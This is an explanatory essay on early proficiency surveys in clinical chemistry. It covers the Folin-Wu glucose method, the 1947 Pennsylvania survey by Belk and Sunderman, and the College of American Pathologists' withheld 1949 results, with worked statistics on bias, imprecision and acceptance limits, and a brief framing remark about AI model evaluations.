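# Early proficiency surveys in clinical chemistry and what a first survey of AI evaluators would need to show

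## What is a proficiency survey, and why did laboratories need one in the 1940s?

In a proficiency survey, an organiser sends identical specimens to many laboratories and compares their results. Hospital laboratories now take part in these surveys routinely. North Americans mostly call the practice proficiency testing, and Europeans call it external quality assessment. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025) lists about twenty countries that legally require laboratories to take part, including the United States.

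In clinical chemistry, the branch of laboratory medicine that measures substances such as glucose and calcium in blood, the first published proficiency surveys date from the late 1940s. Pathologists in Pennsylvania ran one in 1947, the College of American Pathologists followed, and both found hospitals reporting very different figures for the same liquid. Those findings later contributed to reference standards and federal law. They are also relevant to the much newer field of AI evaluation, in which several organisations test the same models and publish what the models can do. Someone who reads one of these reports, like a doctor with one hospital's result, cannot tell from it whether another tester would have got the same answer.

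### From blood to a number

Blood glucose is a good example of a 1940s laboratory test because technicians inferred it from the depth of a blue colour instead of measuring it directly. Most laboratories used some version of a method that the biochemists Otto Folin and Hsien Wu published around 1920. According to *History of the measurement of glucose in urine*, this method became the basis of most glucose estimations in blood and urine.

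The technician first had to remove the protein, which would cloud the liquid. He or she ran 2 ml of blood into 14 ml of water, which burst the red cells, then added 2 ml of sodium tungstate and 2 ml of dilute sulphuric acid. These formed tungstic acid, which made the protein clump. Filter paper caught the clumps and let through a clear filtrate, ten times as dilute as the blood.

To develop the colour, he next put 2 ml of filtrate in a tube with 2 ml of an alkaline copper solution and stood it in boiling water for about six minutes. Glucose turns the copper into cuprous oxide, which then reacts with phosphomolybdic acid to give molybdenum blue (Kumar and Gill, 2018, *To Determine the Blood Glucose Levels by Folin and Wu Method*). More glucose gives a deeper blue.

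A colour alone is not a concentration, so beside the patient's tube stood a second one, which held a known amount of glucose and went through the same heating and colouring. This was the standard. *Simplified methods of determining true sugar in blood* sets out the calculation for a photoelectric colorimeter, an instrument that reads the depth of colour with a light cell. In slightly tidied notation it is

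$$G = \frac{R_u}{R_s} \times m_s \times 500$$

where $G$ is the patient's glucose in milligrams per 100 ml of blood, $R_u$ and $R_s$ are the colour readings of the patient's tube and the standard tube, and $m_s$ is the number of milligrams of glucose in the standard tube. The 500 comes from the dilution: 2 ml of filtrate represents 0.2 ml of blood, and 100 divided by 0.2 is 500. If the standard tube holds 0.2 mg and the two blues match, the patient's glucose is 100 mg per 100 ml, which is about the middle of the normal range.

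The result depends on $m_s$, and the laboratory had only its own word for that value. Someone there had weighed out dry glucose, dissolved it, made it up to volume and labelled the bottle. Manuals of the time assumed that laboratories would prepare their own solutions. Victor Myers's blood-analysis handbook of the 1920s ended with an appendix on standard solutions and reagents, and the War Department's *Methods for Laboratory Technicians* (1941) included sections on volumetric solutions and on "useful laboratory arts and recipes".

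### Where an error could hide

Comparison with a standard cancels any error that affects both tubes equally. If the water bath runs a little cool, both blues come out paler and the ratio hardly changes. Stanley Benedict, a rival of Folin's, attacked the method for "excessive, inevitable and uncontrollable reoxidation of cuprous oxide", meaning that air undid part of the reaction before anybody could read the colour. Folin and Wu designed a special tube in response. Even without it, an equal loss in both tubes would have done little harm, but results suffered when the loss differed from tube to tube, when a pipette delivered slightly too much into one of them, or when one colour faded while the technician was busy with the other. *A photometric adaptation of the somogyi method for the determination of glucose* (1944) offered a different colour reagent whose blue stayed stable for long periods.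 Uneven errors like these push one result up and the next one down, so a technician who ran the same blood twice would have had a fair chance of seeing them.

He would not have detected an error caused by something present in the blood but absent from the standard. Blood contains other substances that react with copper as glucose does, and some of them remained in Folin and Wu's filtrate, so the test measured them as sugar. Michael Somogyi's procedure for preparing the filtrate removes most of these substances along with the protein. *Simplified methods of determining true sugar in blood* reports that when the laboratory used his procedure and changed nothing else, the results were consistently lower, by 10 to 20 mg per 100 ml. On a normal reading, that is an error of a tenth to a fifth, in the same direction for every patient.

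A wrong standard was just as hard to detect. Suppose the glucose had absorbed moisture before it was weighed, so that the standard tube held 0.18 mg instead of the 0.20 mg on the label. Blood that truly contained 100 mg per 100 ml would give a colour ratio of 0.20/0.18, and the formula would give a result of 111. Every other result from that bottle would also be 11 per cent too high. Repeating the analysis would give 111 again, and the close agreement would make the work look good.

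A careful chemist might also have tried a recovery test, in which he adds a known amount of glucose to some blood and checks whether the method measures all of it. But a check that relies on the laboratory's own standard cannot reveal an error in that standard. If he took the added glucose from the same weak stock, he would think he had added 100 mg per 100 ml when he had added 90. The method, calibrated with that stock, would report the 90 as 100, and the test would pass.

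Doctors were no better placed to notice a laboratory's errors. If a hospital's results ran 11 per cent high, a healthy patient with a blood glucose of 90 was reported as 100, and a diabetic at 200 as 222. The diabetic's result was still well above the healthy patient's, and it still fell when treatment worked. A doctor who had learned what was normal from the same laboratory's results would have a normal range that was also too high. He might notice a very large error because it didn't fit the patient's condition. A moderate one would show only if the patient was also tested at a second hospital, and even then the doctor couldn't tell which result was wrong, or whether the patient had simply eaten between the tests.

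Buchta and colleagues write that a conference of the World Health Organization's European office later distinguished internal quality control, in which a laboratory checks its own work from day to day, from external assessment, in which an outside agency establishes whether laboratories agree with one another. Laboratories in the 1940s usually had little of either. Buchta and colleagues credit the early surveys with stimulating the development of internal control, for which laboratories borrowed techniques from manufacturing.

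### How a survey works

The remedy is to measure a specimen from outside whose value does not depend on the laboratory's own solutions. An organiser prepares one batch of material and divides it into portions. The portions must be alike and keep in the post, or the organiser will blame laboratories for differences in the material. The organiser sends them out together and sets a date. Each laboratory measures the analyte, the substance being tested for, and returns its figure. The organiser compares each figure with an assigned value, which is treated as correct for the survey, and tells the laboratory how far off it was. Many surveys also have an allowable error, the largest acceptable deviation from the assigned value.

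An inherent weakness of proficiency surveys is that they probably show a laboratory at something like its best. As Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006) observe in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories*, participants generally know that the specimen comes from a survey. A technician may therefore take more care with it than with the forty tubes from the wards.

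The assigned value can come from three sources. The organiser may know it because he weighed the glucose when preparing the sample. This requires no measurement by a laboratory, but if he dissolves the glucose in plain water, the participants skip the protein step, where they make some of their mistakes. He may instead use a reference method, which is more trustworthy than the routine one, or results from a few expert laboratories in its place. Or he may use the consensus of the participants, usually their average. Buchta and colleagues find that preparation is the least common source today.

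Using the participants' average as the correct value is cheap, but it can mislead. If most participants use Folin and Wu's original filtrate, their average will be well above the true sugar value, and a laboratory that has switched to a better filtrate will appear to report low results. An organiser can avoid this unfairness by comparing each laboratory only with its peer group, the participants who use the same method. But that comparison can't reveal the method's own error, because everyone in the group shares it.

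A laboratory can miss the assigned value through bias or imprecision. Bias is a consistent difference between a laboratory's average result and the assigned value. Imprecision is the scatter of its repeated results on the same specimen. The invented results below, in mg per 100 ml, are from two laboratories that each measured a specimen with an assigned value of 100 five times.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
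|---|---|---|
| First result | 111 | 109 |
| Second | 112 | 88 |
| Third | 110 | 97 |
| Fourth | 113 | 115 |
| Fifth | 109 | 91 |
| Mean | 111 | 100 |
| Bias | +11 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.4% | 11.6% |

The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV} = 100 \times \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient of variation lets one compare scatter across analytes that occur at very different concentrations. Laboratory A's results are biased but hardly scatter, which is what a weak standard would produce. Laboratory B's results are unbiased but scattered because of poor technique. Its five results average to the correct value, but a patient would receive only one of them, and it could be wrong. Laboratory A needs a new bottle of standard, while Laboratory B needs better pipetting or more consistent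 timing.

If the organiser had asked each laboratory for a single result, he would have received 111 and 109 and thought the two laboratories were nearly identical. Counting passes and failures would not have helped much either, because with an allowable error of 10 mg per 100 ml, A fails three times out of five and B fails twice.

### The syphilis surveys

Before chemists adopted the method, public health workers had for years been sending divided specimens of blood to several laboratories to check the tests for syphilis. For a committee of the American Public Health Association, Gilbert and Langworthy (1926) compiled the clinical histories behind 252 specimens that eight laboratories had examined. The large national studies followed in the 1930s.

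Later accounts disagree about who ran them. Buchta and colleagues name the US military, citing the original report, *The Evaluation of Serodiagnostic Tests for Syphilis in the United States* (Cumming, Hazen and colleagues, 1935). But that report states that the United States Public Health Service sponsored the project at the request of the American Society of Clinical Pathologists. The Surgeon General of the Public Health Service appointed a committee of two syphilis specialists, two clinical pathologists and one officer of the Service. *History of the Wassermann Laboratory*, an account of a Massachusetts state laboratory that took part, also describes the evaluations as the joint work of the Service and the Society.

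The Public Health Service was a civilian body and, judging by the original report, the military attribution is a mistake. *Syphilis. Efficiency of State and local laboratories in performance of serodiagnostic tests* (1937) came from the Service's Venereal Diseases Division, which was then part of the Treasury Department. The confusion may well come from the title of Surgeon General, which the head of the Army's medical department also held. The War Department prepared its manual for technicians under his direction.

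The first study examined the tests more than the laboratories. Thirteen serologists, specialists in such blood tests, examined 14,238 comparable blood samples and 2,860 of spinal fluid, according to *Serodiagnostic Tests for Syphilis as Performed by Thirty-Nine State Laboratories* (Parran, Hazen and colleagues, 1937). Cumming and colleagues had claimed to follow the conditions of ordinary practice as far as possible. But the people who had devised the methods did the testing in their own laboratories, and the committee admitted that these conditions were "relatively ideal" and that other laboratories might not match the results. It therefore measured the performance of thirty state, municipal or private laboratories in a second study, and of thirty-nine state laboratories in a third. By then the committee was asking whether a method that worked for its inventor also worked for other people,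 which a hospital chemist would have wanted to know too.

The national evaluation that began in 1937 admitted only state laboratories and the people who had devised the tests. Hospitals took part through state programmes instead. Hardy's *Intrastate Evaluations of Syphilis Serology* reports that in 1951 forty state, territorial and city programmes covered about 4,200 laboratories, most of them in hospitals, clinics or private practice, and sent out more than 200,000 specimens a year. Most of these programmes used a reference laboratory's results as their control, and two states used the participants' average, so two of the three sources of an assigned value were already in use. Pennsylvania's programme had run for eleven years by then and sent twenty specimens a year to each of 254 laboratories. By the time of the 1947 chemistry survey, many of the state's hospitals had been having their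 syphilis results checked by an outsider for years, but not their glucose results.

We can only infer why chemistry had nothing comparable. Technical difficulty is a very unlikely reason, since anyone with a good balance and some pure glucose could prepare a specimen of known concentration. Governments had a direct interest in whether syphilis tests worked, because the disease was contagious and the object of a national campaign. It had its own federal division, and from 1938 New York law required a blood test for it in pregnancy. A wrong glucose result, however, harmed one patient at a time, and no agency was responsible for finding such errors. Chemists also did not yet have much of a profession through which to find them. *Clinical Chemistry through Clinical Chemistry* (Rej, 2004) dates the modern discipline, its American association and its journal to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when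 the first chemistry surveys also appeared.

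## What did the 1947 Pennsylvania survey do and find?

In 1947 W. P. Belk and the pathologist F. William Sunderman published *A Survey of the Accuracy of Chemical Analyses in Clinical Laboratories* in the American Journal of Clinical Pathology. About sixty laboratories in and around Pennsylvania had analysed specimens for the survey, and only about a third of the results were satisfactory. Histories of proficiency testing in clinical chemistry usually begin with this paper.

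### From an exchange of serum to a state survey

The survey grew out of an informal arrangement among colleagues. According to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, Sunderman returned from the war to his post at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and in 1945 he met other laboratory professionals from the state to discuss shared problems, including recurring inaccurate results. They agreed to send one another specimens of serum, the clear liquid that remains after blood clots, and to report their results.

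Nobody had assigned the serum a value beforehand, so the exchange could not show which hospitals were wrong. The disagreement still alarmed people, and the Committee on Laboratories of the Pennsylvania Medical Society asked for a check on the accuracy of the more common chemical measurements in hospitals throughout the state. To measure accuracy and not just agreement, the organisers would need specimens whose contents they knew.

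Later sources date the survey to three different years. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995), a Heritage Foundation paper against laboratory regulation, dates Sunderman's analyses to 1945. The historical timeline of the College of American Pathologists (CAP) dates the statewide survey to 1946. Eckfeldt's *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability* and *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) both give 1947.

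Most of this conflict disappears if the colleagues exchanged serum in 1945, the hospitals analysed the survey specimens in 1946, and the paper came out in 1947. Mahkorn's date still fits badly. She describes figures that a federal official used in 1967 to defend a claim about laboratory error rates, and an exchange without assigned values could hardly have produced an error rate. Her source is Sunderman's 1992 article, and she has probably confused the exchange with the survey. The 1946 date for the survey depends on CAP's statement.

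It is unclear how Belk and Sunderman divided the work. Belk's name comes first on the paper, but CAP describes the survey as the work of Pennsylvania pathologists under Sunderman's direction, and neither CAP nor the Wisconsin laboratory mentions Belk. These later accounts may understate Belk's part, since Sunderman had more chances to tell the story. He was a founding member of CAP's board and wrote histories of proficiency testing in 1975 and 1992. Dark Intelligence Group, a publisher of laboratory trade news, reported that he worked until a few weeks before his death in 2003, at the age of 104.

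### Specimens, analytes and limits

Eckfeldt, a Minnesota pathologist presenting CAP's view of such surveys, counts 59 laboratories in "PA and surrounding states", and Ricós and colleagues say around 60. CAP's word "statewide" is therefore slightly too narrow, though most of the laboratories were presumably in Pennsylvania.

Eckfeldt says the survey covered seven analytes, while Ricós and colleagues say nine. Eckfeldt is probably more reliable, because he reproduces the paper's charts for glucose and haemoglobin, the red protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and his other counts are exact. Ricós and colleagues may have counted solutions instead of substances, since sending two of the seven analytes at two concentrations and the other five at one would make nine solutions. But that is only a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with Eckfeldt's figure of 24 samples. Twenty-four does not divide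 evenly by seven or by nine, so either some analytes had more specimens than others or some specimens were used for several analytes.

Ricós and colleagues describe the specimens as aqueous (water-based) solutions. This makes sense for glucose, because weighing out the dry sugar would have given the organisers a known concentration, which the exchange of serum had lacked. Haemoglobin fits the description less well because it comes from red blood cells. The organisers would have needed blood or a solution made from it, and somebody would probably have had to measure the haemoglobin content by a method the organisers trusted. "Aqueous" may therefore be accurate for most of the specimens but imprecise for the rest.

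It is also not certain how the organisers decided what the right answer was. At least for the weighed solutions, they probably used the known concentration, since it would have been odd to prepare a solution of known concentration and then ignore it. However, Ehrmeyer and Laessig (1995), in *Proficiency Testing 1995-2000*, write that Belk and Sunderman wanted to tell directors when their results departed from the "collective, wisdom of the group". Read literally, this means that the assigned value was the participants' average, but Ehrmeyer and Laessig are summarising the survey's purpose in a sentence, not describing its calculations. If the organisers did use the average, the survey measured disagreement and could not have detected an error that most of the hospitals shared.

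Belk and Sunderman classed results as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or gross errors, which required two limits for each analyte, one separating satisfactory from unsatisfactory results and a wider one beyond which an error was gross. There were no agreed limits, so they or the committee must have relied on judgement. Organisers continued to do so for a long time. Ricós and colleagues note that in the 1990s the largest deviation European surveys accepted for cholesterol still ranged from 3 to 18 per cent, depending on the organiser.

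### Two results in three outside the limits

Ricós and colleagues report that, on average across the analytes, about 35 per cent of results were satisfactory, about 50 per cent were unsatisfactory and 15 per cent were gross errors. These are percentages of results, not of hospitals. If each hospital returned one result for each of seven analytes, a typical hospital would have had two or three satisfactory results, three or four unsatisfactory ones and one gross error.

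The overall figure of about 35 per cent is an average, so it does not show how the seven analytes differed. Three of them could have had 80 per cent of their results within the limits if the other four had almost none. The remedy would depend on whether the failure was general or confined to a few analytes. A general failure points to poor training or equipment, while a confined one points to the methods or standards for those analytes. We cannot tell which occurred from the summary in Ricós and colleagues, and it would be a mistake to quote 35 per cent as the success rate for glucose or for haemoglobin.

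The split also does not show whether the hospitals' results were too high or too low, and different patterns of error could give the same 35 per cent. If most glucose results had been too high by a similar amount, the hospitals would have agreed with one another fairly well and still have failed. If the results had been evenly divided above and below the assigned value, a patient who moved from one hospital to another could have seen his measured glucose rise or fall by the sum of the two hospitals' errors.

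### How the choice of limits affects the failure rate

A failure rate depends on the limits as well as on the laboratories, and a rough calculation shows how strongly. Suppose that the errors followed a normal, or bell-shaped, curve centred on the assigned value. A limit of $L$ on either side then accepts a share $P$ of the results:

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. If $P$ is 0.35, then $L$ is about $0.45\sigma$. In other words, the limit for a satisfactory result was less than half the standard deviation of the errors. With the same errors and different limits, the survey would have come out as follows.

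| Width of the limit, compared with the actual one | Satisfactory results |
|---|---|
| Half as wide | 18% |
| The actual limit | 35% |
| One and a half times as wide | 50% |
| Twice as wide | 64% |
| Three times as wide | 83% |

If the committee had doubled the limits, nearly two-thirds of the results would have counted as satisfactory without any hospital doing better work. This is the main reason to be cautious about the headline figure.

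The same formula gives some idea of how widely the results were spread. Eckfeldt gives the federal limit for glucose, under rules that followed a 1988 law, as 10 per cent either side of the target. If Belk and Sunderman had allowed that much, and 35 per cent of results had met it, the standard deviation of the errors would have been about 22 per cent. On a specimen of 100 mg per 100 ml, about a third of the hospitals would then have reported less than 78 or more than 122. If Belk and Sunderman had allowed only 5 per cent, the standard deviation would have been about 11 per cent, and about a third of the hospitals would have reported less than 89 or more than 111. That would still be a poor performance on a liquid of known strength, though much less shocking.

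Real errors do not follow the curve so neatly, since a misplaced decimal point or a swapped tube can put a result almost anywhere. But the count of gross errors doesn't depend on the curve. Even someone who thought the limit for a satisfactory result far too strict, and rejected only gross errors, would have rejected 15 per cent of the results. The limit for a gross error was also a matter of judgement. If the errors were roughly normal, it was about three times as far out as the limit for a satisfactory result, so it was probably not harsh.

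### Who took part, and what they analysed

No law required hospitals to join the survey. Directors who volunteer for an outside check are likely to be those who already worry about accuracy, and if so, the failure rate across the state was higher than the survey's. Some support for this comes from much later, when federal rules required doctors' office laboratories to enrol in a proficiency survey by January 1994. Ehrmeyer and Laessig found significant problems, particularly among laboratories taking part for the first time. Inexperience with surveys may explain some of those problems, and nearly every hospital in the 1940s was inexperienced with chemistry surveys. It is also possible that directors who suspected trouble were especially keen to have someone look into it, but this seems less likely, because a director with something to hide could have stayed out.

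The participants were also a minority of the state's laboratories. Pennsylvania's programme for checking syphilis tests covered 254 laboratories in 1951, so the 59 in the chemistry survey would have been less than a quarter of that number even if all of them had been in Pennsylvania. Self-selection could have changed the size of the problem but could not have created it. Even if the other 195 laboratories had returned as many results each and made no errors, about 15 per cent of the results from all 254 would still have been unsatisfactory or worse.

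Chance is a smaller worry. The several hundred results are not fully independent, because one careless technician or one bad balance can affect several analytes at the same hospital. But even if each hospital counts as a single observation, the usual margin of error on a failure rate of 65 per cent is only about 12 percentage points either way.

The effect of the specimens is harder to judge. Sugar is easier to analyse in plain water than in blood, because water contains no protein to remove and nothing else that Folin and Wu's method would measure as glucose. A hospital could therefore have measured glucose correctly in the survey and still got it wrong for every patient. To the extent that this happened, the survey understated the errors in patients' results.

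Artificial material can also make laboratories look worse than they are, because a method designed for patients' blood may react differently to other material. Ricós and colleagues describe a Dutch programme from the 2000s that sent its participants two kinds of material for measuring the same six enzymes. With material that behaved like patients' serum, the coefficient of variation between laboratories ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 per cent across the enzymes. With the programme's regular material, the variation between the same laboratories was about twice as large, from 4.6 to 10.8 per cent.

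CAP made a similar comparison in 1994 when, according to Eckfeldt, it sent fresh frozen serum to 700 laboratories that were also analysing its ordinary survey specimens. Each method's average error on the fresh serum showed how badly the method was calibrated. Subtracting this from the error on a survey specimen left the error caused by the specimen itself, which chemists call matrix bias. Belk and Sunderman had no such comparison, so they could not have separated the two kinds of error in the failures they found. But matrix bias probably does not explain most of the failures on glucose dissolved in water, because glucose is a simple, stable molecule, unlike an enzyme, whose activity depends heavily on its surroundings.

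A mistake by the organisers would also have inflated the failure rate. If they had weighed the glucose wrongly, or if bacteria had consumed some of it in the post, careful hospitals would have reported the true content and failed. Their results would have differed from the assigned value in the same direction, and anyone who plotted them would have had a good chance of noticing.

Finally, the hospitals may have taken special care over the survey specimens. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, says that laboratories test survey samples and patients' specimens in significantly different ways, and that it is hard to establish that performance on one matches performance on the other. In 1946 extra care would presumably have made the results better than those of everyday work, but it would not have helped a hospital whose standard solution was wrong.

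The volunteers, the easy specimens and the special care probably made the hospitals look better than they were, while strict limits could have made them look much worse. The exact figure of 65 per cent outside the limits is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often patients received a wrong result. Mahkorn reports that Sunderman himself objected in 1967 when federal officials told Congress that more than a quarter of all laboratory tests gave erroneous results and then cited his old analyses as support. The survey is much better evidence for the modest claim that serious errors on common tests were frequent among hospitals that had agreed to be checked.

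### A warning to the director

Belk and Sunderman wanted the survey to educate. According to Ehrmeyer and Laessig, they believed that a competent laboratory director who learned of a problem would correct it. Belk and Sunderman did not ask for penalties or for an inspector to follow up bad results. This was a natural view for pathologists to take of other pathologists, and it was also practical, because a hospital that expected punishment would have had little reason to volunteer.

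The small number of specimens mattered most here, because the scheme relied on the director being able to tell from his results that something was wrong. Laboratory B from the earlier table was correct on average but passed only three times in five. If its director happened to pass on a single specimen, he would see no reason to change anything. If he failed, he might throw away a good standard solution. Ehrmeyer and Laessig list the use of too few samples among the general criticisms of proficiency surveys, because it means that good laboratories sometimes fail and bad ones may pass.

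Ehrmeyer and Laessig nevertheless think later experience supports Belk and Sunderman's trust in directors. In Wisconsin's 1994 programme, 15 per cent of the doctors' office laboratories failed cholesterol on the first survey and 12 per cent failed on the second, but only about 3 per cent failed both. They conclude that most laboratories with problems had corrected them by the second survey.

The figures can also be read less favourably. If 3 per cent failed twice, then about 12 per cent failed the first survey and passed the second, while about 9 per cent did the reverse, so almost as many laboratories got worse as got better. Some directors no doubt found and fixed a fault, but much of the change looks like chance, given how few specimens were tested. If failure had been pure chance in both surveys, just under 2 per cent would have failed twice, which isn't far from 3 per cent.

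A Pennsylvania laboratory director who learned from Belk and Sunderman that his laboratory's glucose result was bad had the same problem. Before he could correct the error, he had to find out whether it would recur, and for that he needed more samples of known concentration from outside his laboratory.

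## What did the College of American Pathologists find, and why did it withhold the first results?

CAP mailed its first national survey in 1949, and about 500 laboratories sent back results. The results varied so widely that CAP's board decided not to publish them. CAP kept running surveys, rarely at first, and by the late 1960s it was sending out specimens four times a year.

### From a proposal to 650 laboratories

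CAP's first bylaws, adopted in December 1946, gave the board power to set standards for hospital laboratories and to issue certificates. *In Pursuit of Excellence* (Wagner, Carson and colleagues, 1997), CAP's history of its first fifty years, recounts that Belk and Sunderman both helped plan how CAP would use that power. By late 1947 one committee was preparing "a test run of chemical unknowns" and had engaged a biometrician, a statistician who works on biological data. In November the Standards Committee proposed a survey of 100 to 200 laboratories, with Sunderman as referee. The committee wanted to measure accuracy before distributing solutions that laboratories could use to calibrate their methods.

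By the time of the mailing, the survey had grown to 650 participants. If about 500 replied, the response rate was 77 per cent, which is high for a voluntary exercise. The other 150 may have included laboratories that had trouble with the specimens and preferred not to report it.

The participants were probably all CAP members, since CAP did not open its surveys to other laboratories until 1961. Only pathologists with a specialist certificate could be full members. The survey was national, but it probably excluded doctors' offices that had a colorimeter and commercial laboratories without a pathologist.

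CAP sent solutions of glucose, urea, chloride and calcium in water. It sent cholesterol in chloroform because cholesterol hardly dissolves in water. Each substance came at two concentrations. A laboratory that measured everything would have returned ten results, so the survey could have produced about 5,000.

Wagner and colleagues list seven substances in the Pennsylvania survey (haemoglobin, glucose, urea nitrogen, chloride, calcium, total protein and albumin), which supports Eckfeldt's count. CAP dropped haemoglobin and the two protein measurements and added cholesterol, making five. An organiser could weigh out a fairly pure chemical and know the concentration for every substance except cholesterol. When CAP began to sell standard solutions in 1951, it decided against one for cholesterol because pure material was hard to obtain. The same difficulty could have made the survey's assigned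 value for cholesterol uncertain.

Wagner and colleagues write that the earliest surveys sent each laboratory its own figures alongside target values from several reference laboratories. If CAP did this in 1949, it could use the reference laboratories' values to check the weighing, and the participants learned how they had done, whatever the board decided about telling others.

### What a second concentration adds

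If a laboratory reports 111 for a glucose solution of 100 mg per 100 ml, its director knows that something is wrong but has little idea what. A second solution of a different strength narrows the possibilities. Suppose that a laboratory's average result $y$ depends on the true concentration $x$ in a straight line:

$$y = a + bx$$

Here $a$ is an error of fixed size, which the laboratory adds to every result, and $b$ is a multiplier, which makes the error grow with the concentration. A perfect laboratory has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. One specimen gives one equation for two unknowns, so many combinations fit. Two specimens, with true values $x_1$ and $x_2$ and results $y_1$ and $y_2$, settle both:

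$$b = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}, \qquad a = y_1 - b\,x_1$$

The two laboratories below are invented.

| | Result at 100 | Result at 300 | Multiplier $b$ | Fixed error $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory C | 111 | 333 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Laboratory D | 111 | 311 | 1.00 | 11 |

C and D give the same result on the weaker solution but different results on the stronger one. C reads 11 per cent high at every concentration, as it would if its standard solution were weaker than its label. D adds 11 to every result, perhaps because an impure reagent puts the same extra colour into every patient's tube. A new bottle of standard would correct C's error but not D's. D's error hardly matters to a diabetic at 300, but it would turn a dangerously low 50 into 61, while C would report 55 or 56.

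This works only if the laboratory's scatter is small. If it measures each solution once, with a standard deviation $s$ at both levels, the standard error of $b$ is $\sqrt{2}\,s/(x_2 - x_1)$. For Laboratory A in the first table, with $s = 1.6$, that is about 0.01, so a multiplier of 1.11 is very unlikely to be chance. For Laboratory B, with $s = 11.6$, it is about 0.08, so 1.11 could easily be chance. An organiser also needs a third level to detect a method that goes wrong only at high concentrations, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

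With 500 laboratories, however, much of the scatter averages out. If most errors had grown in proportion to the concentration, bad standards would have been the first cause to suspect, and CAP's plan to distribute good ones would have looked sound. W. J. Youden, a statistician at the National Bureau of Standards, popularised a graph for a related purpose. It plots each laboratory as a dot, with its result on one specimen along the bottom and its result on a similar specimen up the side. If the dots lie along the diagonal, laboratories that read high on one specimen also read high on the other, and bias is the main problem. A round cloud suggests imprecision. CAP later consulted Youden about its criteria for acceptable results, according to the Bureau report *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics* (Finkel and Rowen, 1973).

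### The decision of June 1949

In its accounts of the survey, CAP describes the variations in results only as very large and gives no figure. Its website reproduces a chart from the survey, with the minutes of the June 1949 meeting at which the board discussed it, but the accompanying text gives no error rate and no breakdown by substance. We therefore cannot tell whether the country as a whole did better or worse than Pennsylvania, where about a third of the results were satisfactory. We also cannot tell whether results were worse for glucose than for calcium, or whether the errors grew with concentration. The best evidence that the errors were serious is that the board, which consisted of pathologists, was alarmed.

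The board decided to delay publication until it had found ways to improve performance, which is the only reason Wagner and colleagues give. According to CAP's website, the board also thought that the results could do great harm if people misinterpreted them, and that somebody might use them against pathologists.

Pathologists in 1949 had reason to feel vulnerable. The American Medical Association had recognised their work as the practice of medicine only in 1943. Insurers often paid hospitals for laboratory tests, so pathologists had to bargain with administrators for their share, and some hospitals were putting laboratories under lay control. The College of American Pathologists' *Brief History of the Formation and Transformation of the House of Delegates* acknowledges that dissatisfaction with status and pay was the main force behind CAP's founding. An administrator who wanted to replace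 his pathologist with a cheaper chemist could have supported his case with a survey in which pathologists' laboratories measured the concentration of a sugar solution incorrectly, even though the survey did not compare pathologists with anyone else.

The board's first reason had some merit. A director who read that glucose results were unreliable could do little to improve his own without a standard he could trust, and in 1949 he could not easily buy one. Patients could do even less, because an anonymous table would not have told them which hospital to avoid. The fear of misuse also had some basis, given how federal officials used Sunderman's old analyses in 1967.

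But Belk and Sunderman had published equally embarrassing results two years earlier, in a journal that pathologists read, so the problem was already public. Withholding the national figures mainly made it easier to believe that the trouble was confined to Pennsylvania. According to Wagner and colleagues, CAP meant its early surveys primarily to assess the general state of the art, and such an assessment is of little use to people who never see it. Directors of laboratories outside the survey had as much reason to worry as those inside it, and the doctors who ordered the tests were in a worse position still. If the doctors had known that two hospitals could differ widely on the same glucose solution, they could have repeated a doubtful test before acting on it, without waiting for a new standard.

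The board also had a conflict of interest. CAP existed partly to improve pathologists' standing and pay, and the board was deciding whether outsiders should learn of pathologists' mistakes. This does not prove that its concern for remedies was insincere. CAP had planned to distribute calibrating solutions before it saw any results, and it did so in 1951. But CAP still did not publish once the solutions were on sale, when the board's stated reason for waiting had largely gone. A two-year delay seems defensible to me only if publication followed, and fear of embarrassment explains the longer silence much better than concern for remedies does.

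### Four years, then seven

CAP did not run its next chemistry survey until 1953 or 1954. Wagner and colleagues give both dates in different chapters, perhaps because the survey began late in 1953 and ended in 1954. Of the 562 participants, 473 (84 per cent) returned results. Accuracy had improved little or not at all since 1949. The third chemistry survey followed in 1960. In June 1954 the board also approved surveys in bacteriology, haematology and parasitology, but CAP did not carry out the first of these until 1958 and seems never to have run the other two.

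Surveys so far apart could describe the profession, but they were of little help to a laboratory director. A laboratory can change its technicians, instruments and methods in seven years, so a bad result in 1953 was almost no guide to its work in 1960. Sunderman was meanwhile running a more useful service for directors, which began in 1949 when the Virginia pathologists' society asked him for monthly samples. He sent each laboratory an analysis of its results with a review of the methods and a reading list. The service spread to Indiana and Alabama and eventually had more than 1,000 participants. With a specimen every month, a director could see within half a year whether his laboratory's glucose results were consistently high or had been high only once.

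CAP moved towards regular surveys in May 1961, when its board gave the Standards Committee a new mandate to evaluate, certify and survey. CAP invited more than 9,000 laboratory directors, members or not, to subscribe. Thirty laboratories in Australia took part that year, along with others in Canada. *Seventy-five years of service* (Sullivan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) also treats the opening to all laboratories as the turning point.

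The committee settled its procedure in September 1962. Participants would receive the unknown specimen with the criteria for judging it, then the expected values and a short bibliography a week to ten days later. An analysis of everyone's results would follow after three months, and a fuller evaluation after about a year. Releasing the expected values early meant a director could look for his mistake while the same reagents were still on the shelf. But unless CAP refused late returns, a laboratory that had not yet sent in its results could have copied the expected values.

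### What the surveys of the 1960s measured

About 1,200 laboratories joined the first Comprehensive Survey in 1963, at a price of $40. Its specimens resembled patients' material more closely than plain solutions did, and it covered blood grouping, blood smears and parasites as well as chemistry. Wagner and colleagues reproduce the figures for one chemical result, sodium in serum. The average was 139 milliequivalents per litre, and CAP counted how many results fell within 3 and within 6 units of it.

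| Method | Within 3 units | Within 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 73.1% | 91.7% |
| Flame photometer, direct | 71.2% | 90.9% |
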